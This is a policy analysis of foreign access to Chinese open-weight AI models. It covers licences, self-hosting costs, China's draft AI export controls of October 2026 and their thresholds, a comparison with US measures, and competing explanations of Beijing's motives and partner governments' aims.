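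Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the AI market in 2025 at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, where the leading American chatbots are officially unavailable. It put the share at between 11% and 14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda. These figures probably reflect use of DeepSeek's free chat app more than use of downloaded weights.

Developers have other reasons to choose an open-weight model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* puts openness near the top of their considerations, alongside performance. A hospital, for example, can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a university can retrain a model in a local language, as the team in Uganda did with Qwen 3.

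Price matters too. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks. Published weights limit what a developer can charge, because other cloud companies can host the same model. When Zhipu raised its API prices in 2026, for example, a customer using a GLM model with published weights could move to another host instead of switching models, as a customer of a closed model would have to.

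### What the licences allow

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Other developers add conditions, but most of these affect only very large companies.

| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Qwen 3 open-weight models (2025) | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
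| Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | Display the name "Kimi K2" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Llama 4, from Meta (2025) | Meta's own | Ask Meta for a licence if the company has over 700 million monthly users |

A start-up in Lagos could build a business on any of the three Chinese models in the table and owe the developer nothing. But these licences cover only what the developers have published. Developers usually don't release their training data or much of their training method, so a user can modify the model but can't reproduce it.

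### What a user still needs

The largest models are free to download but expensive to run. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, or half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill ten chips. A user would realistically need two servers with eight chips each to leave room for the text the model is working on.

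If each server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, the pair costs $150,000 a year. Together they could draw about 20 kilowatts. If they ran constantly, they would use 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as a thousand people in Kenya. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would add about $26,000 a year.

For the same $176,000, a customer could buy about 53 billion tokens a year from Moonshot at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, assuming five tokens of input for each token of output. Few universities or small companies need that many. Running the model themselves makes sense mainly for large users and those who can't send their data abroad. Anyone who does so also needs engineers to maintain the system, and in many poor countries such engineers are harder to find than money for the servers.

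Smaller models need much less hardware. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and can run on a good laptop without an internet connection. It is far less capable than Kimi K3 but may be more useful to a rural clinic.

### What companies can and can't take back

A developer can remove a model from Hugging Face but can't delete the copies people have already made. The law also favours the user, because the Apache licence expressly grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission and the MIT licence has no expiry date. A downloaded copy of V4-Pro would therefore keep working after a change of management at DeepSeek or an order from Beijing.

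Access to future releases is much less certain. Some leading Chinese models are already closed, including Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights today, people abroad would keep a model about three months behind the best one on sale. After a year, that model would be about fifteen months behind if the best models kept improving at the same pace. It could still translate letters and write simple programs, but it would be a poor substitute for a new model in work such as finding security flaws, where attackers might have a better one.

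### The talks of summer 2026

In June 2026 Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the Ministry of Commerce led the talks and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The government had not yet decided anything, and the only proposal in circulation was an unofficial one from a roundtable of legal scholars.

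Reuters reported on the talks in July. Participants included Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Zhipu, and the talks also covered the companies' unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

In public, the government was encouraging openness. On July 17, days after the report, Xi endorsed open-source AI in his speech in Shanghai, and the planning agency's action plan promoted the sharing of large models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before. AKE Group's *China* (2026) notes that independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

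Xi's endorsement and the talks may have been less contradictory than they seem, since a government can favour open models in general and still want a say over the most powerful ones. In August, Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had predicted a more closed Chinese system since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet the open releases had continued.

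### Announcement No. 48

On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed the first formal rules to come out of this debate. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) asked for comments on adding 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

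CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* explains that the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and that in July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. A 2020 revision added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm.

China's technology-export regulations ban the export of prohibited technologies and require a licence for restricted ones. Getting a licence normally takes two steps. Officials first have up to 30 working days to decide whether the company may negotiate a contract. Once the company has signed one, they have up to another 15 working days to issue the licence.

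The AI items on the prohibited list include:

- large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for data that bears on national security and the foundations of the economy
- high-performing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work
- AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps changing it

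The restricted list is longer and includes the core technology of the most advanced large models, as well as models trained on "important data", which ranks below core data. It also covers some AI chip designs, fast connections between chips in large computing clusters, and AI that helps people find security flaws.

Rong gives the draft's thresholds for agents, which are unusually detailed. For example, the draft would restrict planning technology that can break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, if it divides the job correctly at least 80% of the time and completes at least 90% of the steps. Many coding tools on sale in 2026 may come close to these thresholds, so the rules on agents could affect more products than the rules on models.

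### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if it met any one of three tests, according to both Rong and *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

1. Compute: training used at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations.
2. Size: the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Ranking: its capabilities are among the top ten in the world.

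The compute test is harder to meet than it may look. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Most large Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only that active fraction counts. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

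6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, not counting any later training. The size test counts all parameters, so a model built like this is likely to exceed 2 trillion parameters long before it reaches the compute limit.

A company could avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model, but the ranking test might still apply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but Rong ranks it in the global top ten. Rankings depend on who does the testing, so a model near tenth place could be restricted under one ranking but not another. Rankings also change with every major release, so a model that meets only the ranking test would stop meeting it once enough others overtook it, while a 2-trillion-parameter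 model would still meet the size test. The ministry's spokesperson said officials would remove outdated technologies from the catalogue as the field advanced.

### What the draft leaves open

A model that meets one of the tests can still reach foreign users in several ways. The ministry told Xinhua that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a student in Peru types a question into DeepSeek's website, the model stays on DeepSeek's servers and the student receives only the answer.

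| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | No licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | No licence |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
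| Company installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

For open-source releases, the ministry promises that companies can export technology essentially as soon as they report it (即报即出). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models released in the past are exempt, while future releases can qualify for automatic licences. Getting an automatic licence should take a company little time. But the draft treats publishing a powerful new model as an export, so the developer would need the state's permission even if the state nearly always gave it.

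The rules therefore restrict access least when the provider can cut it off. A developer would need an ordinary licence to supply a foreign bank with its own copy of an unpublished model.

The ministry says it will offer members of the World AI Cooperation Organization "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports that they need for capacity-building, sharing technology and making rules together. This is the first specific advantage of membership to appear in a Chinese rule, though the rule is still a draft. It could help a ministry in Ethiopia that wants to run a Chinese model on its own servers. But the Ethiopian ministry would still need a company willing to supply the model, and the draft doesn't require any company to do so or limit what it may charge.

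### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 exceeds the limit in the size test by 40%, which alone would make its core technology restricted. Its third place in the July rankings suggests it would also meet the ranking test.

But Moonshot has already published Kimi K3's weights, so they are in the public domain as the announcement uses the term, and the draft doesn't cover them. A company in Indonesia can still download, modify and use the model without asking the Chinese government for permission. The exemption doesn't extend to what Moonshot kept private, so it would probably need a licence to sell its unpublished training methods to an Indonesian developer.

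Now suppose Moonshot finishes a successor with 3.5 trillion parameters and hasn't released it. The new model would be restricted from the start, and Moonshot's options would be as follows if the draft became law unchanged:

- It could sell access through its API worldwide without an export licence.
- It could publish the weights under an automatic licence. Once it had done so, the new model would be in the same position as Kimi K3.
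- It could keep the weights private and install a copy on the servers of a bank in Jakarta, for which it would need an ordinary licence. Indonesia belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organization, but a commercial sale to a bank might not count as capacity-building.
- If it had trained the model on core data, it could not export the technology at all.

Moonshot could also do none of these things. The draft concerns what a company may send abroad, so it would give the Indonesian company no claim to the new model even if the licence were certain to be granted.

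### The duty to register

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect at once. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were under way but unfinished on that date. A company must register in four situations:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent.
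2. It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner of the technology, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party.
4. The ministry specifically asks it to register.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. These requirements fit a sale to one customer better than an open release, where anyone could be a recipient and the price is zero.

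DeepSeek and MiniMax are the first AI companies known to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 22 that both had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad, though it did not identify the models. If the report is right, the process took them six days at most. The report also indicates that officials count an open release as a form of licensing abroad.

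The announcement requires companies to register and doesn't mention an approval, but foreign coverage made this sound like a bigger change than it was. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes the two companies as cleared. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the step an approval, though it also points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek.

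Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably better evidence that Chinese companies can still publish model weights. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, nineteen days after announcing the model. It was then the best open-weight model in the world, so it would almost certainly have met the ranking test. Whether Moonshot registered is not public, but the new duty to register did not stop the release.

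The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued final rules by early December. This does not suggest that they have dropped the plan, since the previous revision took from January to July 2025 to go from draft to final version, and the one before that took almost a year. At that pace the registration duty could last well into 2027, and the thresholds could change in the meantime. Two lawyers who took part in the earlier discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had already adjusted some of the AI items to keep up with the industry, and that companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions.

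### A brake on sharing, or routine control

The Chinese government presents the revision as part of the regular management of technology trade, and the ministry says it targets no country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan points out that the United States, the European Union, Japan and others also control technology exports, and argues that regular updates stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work. Global Times is a state newspaper and chose its experts accordingly, but the text of the draft supports much of this account. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the ministry's assurance that the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable.

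The argument that the rules would slow open-weight releases rests mostly on what they would allow later. All three tests pick out models at or near the frontier, which are the ones users abroad would miss most. Officials would know about each important release in advance and could delay it, without a new law, by making the licence less automatic. A developer that depends on Beijing's goodwill might also hold back a model if officials informally asked it to. The July reports show that officials had at least considered keeping unreleased models in China.

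The Chinese government has also shown that it will block a transfer it opposes. Rong describes how Manus, a Chinese AI agent developer, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The case is weak evidence of how officials would treat an open release, because selling a company to a competitor is very different from releasing a model to everyone. But it does show that moving headquarters abroad doesn't put a Chinese developer beyond the government's reach.

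The evidence up to December 2026 favours the routine reading for access today. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly, Moonshot published a leading model, and the draft does not cover apps or APIs. The brake reading is more persuasive about the future, because the draft would give the government a new control that it could tighten quietly. Gradient Flow similarly concludes that Chinese open models are not about to disappear, but that users should stop taking every future release for granted. A foreign government planning a health service around Chinese models would be wise to download the ones it needs and not rely on the next version being available.

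The first real test will come when a Chinese company has a model that officials consider dangerous, perhaps because it is very good at breaking into computer systems. The draft already prohibits or restricts several technologies of this kind. If officials refused to let the company publish the weights, people abroad would miss out on a free model but might be safer. A refusal would not, then, prove that the Chinese government had turned against sharing, especially if American companies were withholding similar models for the same reason.

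### American limits on access to models

The United States proposed a similar control first. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The framework used the same compute threshold that China later proposed. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before most companies had to comply.

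| | US framework, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Other ways to qualify | None | 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| Weights already published | Not covered | Not covered |
| New open-weight release | Not covered | Automatic licence |
| Differences between countries | Easier terms for close allies | Easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |
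| Status in December 2026 | Withdrawn | Draft, with registration in force |

The Chinese draft is stricter on new open-weight releases than the American framework, which did not restrict them. The draft may still have little practical effect if the automatic licences work as promised. The American framework would have mattered less for sharing anyway, because the leading American companies weren't publishing their best models.

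In June 2026 the US government went further than either text. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government dated June 22 reports that the Commerce Department had barred foreign parties from using two AI models. A later issue reports that by July 6 the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, presumably the same measure. The ban was short, but it applied to the use of the models, which the Chinese draft does not restrict. A foreign company whose products depended on one of the models would have had to replace it at once, while a company running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek would not have been affected.

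American companies also restrict access themselves. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

Washington may also limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. AKE Group reports that the release of Kimi K3 revived an American debate over whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips. Trivium China described both governments as squeezing Chinese open models, with Beijing limiting their spread abroad and Washington limiting their entry into the United States. American restrictions would not directly prevent a hospital in Ghana from using Kimi K3, but they could make the model harder to get, because Hugging Face and the largest cloud companies are American and would have to follow American law.

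## How analysts and partner governments explain China's position

No rule obliges Chinese companies to keep releasing free models, and Xi's offers of training and weather warnings run only until 2031. China's reasons for making these offers now partly determine what people abroad can expect later. Analysts and officials mostly give four explanations: China wants customers, political influence, a fairer world, or control over a valuable and risky technology. These explanations imply different outcomes if a Chinese developer took a clear lead. None has done so yet, but Chinese models have come close enough to the frontier to partly test the explanations.

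Much of the debate took place in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of comments from five specialists published in July 2026 by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. None of the five claimed inside knowledge of Beijing's decisions. All were responding to the same speech and related announcements, which may be the only reason they agree where they do. China's position may also have no single motive. Megatrends Afrika's *China's Scientific Cooperation with Africa* argues that a centrally directed strategy can't fully explain this cooperation, because Chinese companies, universities and researchers also start projects themselves.

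### Customers for Chinese technology

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology, particularly while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking. Schaefer expects WAICO to help push developing countries toward Chinese models and equipment.

Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations at Shanghai International Studies University, says something similar in a friendlier tone. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Hao expects WAICO to give Chinese companies a "first-mover advantage" in new markets and thinks AI could become the next phase of the Belt and Road.

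If China mainly wants customers, it would probably continue training officials even if it had a clear lead in AI, since officials who learn on Chinese systems are more likely to buy them. Low prices and free model weights would be less likely to last, because a company with few rivals has less reason to give its product away. Schaefer also notes that the rising cost of training models makes it more tempting to keep them closed.

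The record so far is mixed. Zhipu has raised its API prices, as one would expect from a company that has gained market power. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when no other open-weight model was as good.

Free weights also do little to lock customers in. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China wants open-weight models to become the global default, but that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model anyone can run. Chinese companies could end up with world-class technology and almost no profit. A windfall clause would then collect nothing, and people abroad would have received their share of the gains through low prices.

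### Influence over rules

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, sees China openly trying to win friends outside the West. Costigan points to the planning agency's line about scientific goods for the Global South, and to a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in a new initiative from China's internet regulator. Such lines are aimed at the many countries without a frontier AI laboratory, though they may not impress Washington.

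Costigan also doubts that Beijing would put these principles above its political preferences. Taiwan is building a language model on its own data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project, despite its calls for cultural diversity.

Other analysts disagree about how much the rules themselves matter. *China's Vision for Global AI Governance* (Chhem 2025), a commentary from Cambodia, described the proposal for WAICO as a shift from advancing technology to setting international norms. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS, a Slovak think tank, that the organisation could make state control of information seem normal by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO may do less to shape rules than to build a bloc of support for China at the UN and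 open sales channels for Chinese AI.

If the Chinese government wanted influence, it would probably respond to a lead in AI by expanding the kinds of help that earn public thanks, such as training places and regional centres. It would also have reason to keep model weights free, since withdrawing them would undermine its claim to stand up for poorer countries. It would have little reason to share profits as long as less expensive help won it influence.

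This explanation fits the record fairly well. China's training offers have grown since 2024, and its draft export rules favour WAICO members. It has made no known contribution to the proposed UN fund, where it would have to share the credit. But a government that wanted to control its own spending might do the same.

### Solidarity with developing countries

Chinese officials describe their policy as solidarity. In Shanghai, Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026).

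Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who studies AI governance, told Eco-Business that China's concern about the digital divide was genuine. He called the idea that China would use technical assistance to impose its values a "far-fetched fantasy" and said he was sure China would welcome American help with the training.

Some Chinese scholars are more open about self-interest. In a Fudan University report on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026) name three motives: developing industry, gaining global influence, and escaping rich countries' technology restrictions and monopoly over rules. All three are compatible with solidarity, and most donor countries have mixed motives.

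If solidarity were the main motive, China should share more as it gained the means. Training would expand, prices would fall for poor countries, and companies or the state would eventually share money too. China's help has grown, but none of it increases with Chinese AI earnings. A costly gift that won China neither customers nor diplomatic support would be much better evidence of solidarity, and a large, unconditional payment into the UN fund would come close to that.

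### Know-how and risk

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, says Beijing may have been considering limits on its best models because it fears that advanced AI will behave in ways people can't control, or because it wants to stop know-how from leaking abroad. She believes Xi's July speech contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically.

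Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links China's new attention to safety to its technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are near the frontier, Lu argues, China has to address other countries' concerns if it wants to be a credible leader and win over important markets.

If a Chinese company took the lead, releasing the weights of the best models would be the first form of sharing to end, whether the worry was leakage or danger. Cheap API access could continue, and basic training would hardly be affected.

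The talks and the draft export rules suggest that protecting know-how matters at least as much as preventing danger. In the summer, officials and companies discussed export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises that the October draft singles out top-ranked models. A high rank shows that a model is valuable but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

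Risk plays some part, though. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported. Concern about spreading know-how or risk does not explain why the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, which would spread both. In that case, the wish for customers or influence seems to have outweighed those concerns.

| If China's main motive is... | Cheap access under a clear lead | Free weights | Training | Record up to December 2026 |
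|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Shrinks once customers depend on it | Shrink | Continues | Zhipu raised prices; Moonshot still published a leading model |
| Influence | Continues | Continue | Grows | Bigger training offers; better draft export terms for WAICO members |
| Solidarity | Grows | Grow | Grows | Bigger offers, but no share of earnings |
| Know-how and risk | Continues through APIs | Shrink at the frontier | Continues | Draft controls on top models, with automatic licences for open releases |

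Under all four explanations, China would probably keep offering training even if it took the lead in AI, so more seminars would reveal little about its motives. Free model weights are worth more to many users, but their release is much less certain to continue. How officials treat the first Chinese model that is clearly the world's best would therefore reveal more than speeches.

### What partner governments want

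At the Shanghai conference, ministers from developing countries asked above all for a say in how the world governs AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) quotes Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, as saying that global governance must not marginalise developing countries. Sri Lanka's deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, wanted global governance to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

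The report quotes neither of them criticising China, but they were China's guests, and it comes from a Chinese trade newspaper. In CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle of Friends"?* (2026), the same Fudan centre compiled praise from speakers at its own forum. Such comments are part of the diplomacy, so they are weak evidence of what governments think in private.

Lisinge, an official at the UN Economic Commission for Africa, told the Belt and Road Portal that Africa "does not want just to be a user" of AI applications from elsewhere. Lisinge asked partners to help set up data centres where African researchers could train their own models. These remarks deserve some weight because the Chinese government, which runs the portal, has no obvious reason to emphasize doubts about importing software.

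In China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa*, the Kenyan specialist Nderu recommends using open-weight models as "scaffolding" for training researchers and building African datasets. That would be difficult with API access alone.

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *What to Expect from Africa-China Relations in 2026* (2026) finds African governments' shared aims "less clearly articulated" than China's, which include winning African support for its global initiatives. The centre is part of the US Defense Department, so it is not a neutral observer. If its finding is right, China has more freedom to decide what to offer.

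Brazil wants technology from both the United States and China. Celso Amorim, President Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, told a security conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026 that technology "is never neutral". According to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026), Amorim also warned that major powers can use international organisations to advance their own agendas. Larissa Wachholz, of a Brazilian think tank, was less worried about Chinese capital because Brazil applies the same investment rules to everyone.

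When Brazil signed an AI agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek, Brazil's acting science minister, Luis Fernandes, said the aim was joint development and knowledge transfer, according to Digital Watch's *Serpro joins Brazil-China AI cooperation protocol*. *O Levante dos Algoritmos do Sul*, a University of Brasília analysis by Mesquita and Lucena, describes Brazil's partnership with China as part of a deliberate BRICS strategy to challenge Silicon Valley. In that view, Brazil is pursuing a political aim of its own as well as receiving Chinese help.

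*ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that Malaysia's policy of neutrality includes access to chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. It cites the brief American order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models as a reason not to rely on Washington. It argues that building basic capacity matters far more for Cambodia and Laos than balancing the United States and China. Even Malaysia has a shortage of engineers, needing 50,000 but producing only 5,000 engineering graduates a year.

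Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips, as part of what the Fudan report calls a sovereign AI ecosystem. Malaysia can keep the models whatever Beijing decides, but it will need new chips and probably newer models. The project could shift some of Malaysia's dependence from American companies to Chinese ones.

Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, says that both Washington and Beijing have become more willing to press Southeast Asia in public, according to NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge University, studied 327 policy documents from four international groupings and concluded that most of the world rejects having to choose between the two powers. This is plausible, but the documents are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because China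 and the United States both belong to two of the groupings, APEC and the G20, whose joint texts are unlikely to take sides.

None of these officials or specialists asked for a share of Chinese companies' profits, perhaps because most of the companies haven't made any. They asked for engineers, data centres and models they can adapt, which are closer to what China already offers, though they want much more.

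### What surveys show about trust

The best survey evidence concerns regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 27% did and 60% did not, compared with 37% and 48% for the United States. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, all countries that China courts diplomatically. But at least six in ten people in Kenya and Nigeria also trusted the United States, so trust in China there doesn't imply a preference for it over the United States.

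Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) found that views of China had since improved across 20 countries, while views of the United States had worsened. People who like China are more likely to trust it on AI, so trust in its regulation of AI may also have risen.

*The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 officials, researchers, businesspeople and others. About 40% trusted China, and trust slightly exceeded distrust for the first time since the survey began in 2019. If forced to choose, 52% would side with China over the United States. This was an online survey of people who follow regional affairs, so it doesn't represent the wider public. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* adds that more respondents worry about China's growing influence than welcome it.

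These results are about regulation and general trust. A Nigerian could trust Beijing to regulate AI and still expect Chinese companies to keep all their profits.

### Chinese proposals for dividing the gains

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, a study led from Zhejiang University in China, warn of a new "great divergence" between countries. In their account, a few countries invent the models and control the platforms, while others supply raw data and cheap labour, such as labelling data or screening disturbing content, and get little of the value.

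The study sets out five pathways: open-source innovation on the DeepSeek model, the UN's Global Digital Compact, investment in infrastructure and skills, people-centred rules for applications, and data sharing with local control. None of the headings mentions profits, taxes or payments between countries. Yao similarly wants cooperation to move from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building", with local computing power, models for neglected languages and safety tools. Such cooperation could leave poorer countries with lasting abilities, but it would give them no claim on Chinese companies' earnings.

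Most Chinese proposals to redistribute AI wealth would share it within China. Chen Mingsheng (2024), an economist at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in a Marxist analysis that automation will create great wealth and gradually make a universal basic income, or something like it, necessary, legitimate and feasible. The article is about common prosperity for the people of China.

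In June 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, raised the idea of an "AI substitution tax" as part of stronger safety nets for workers, according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes 'AI Tax' to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). Jiang's concern was job losses, though a government could send part of the revenue from such a tax abroad.

No Chinese scholar is known to have proposed a scheme for dividing AI profits between countries that specifies a rate, a payer and a recipient, although one could exist in a less visible journal. Foreign researchers have gone further. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes the redistribution of economic gains, and O'Keefe and colleagues worked out rates for companies in 2020. A Chinese scheme would have to specify whether Chinese companies, the Chinese state or both should pay, which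 the capacity-building proposals leave open.
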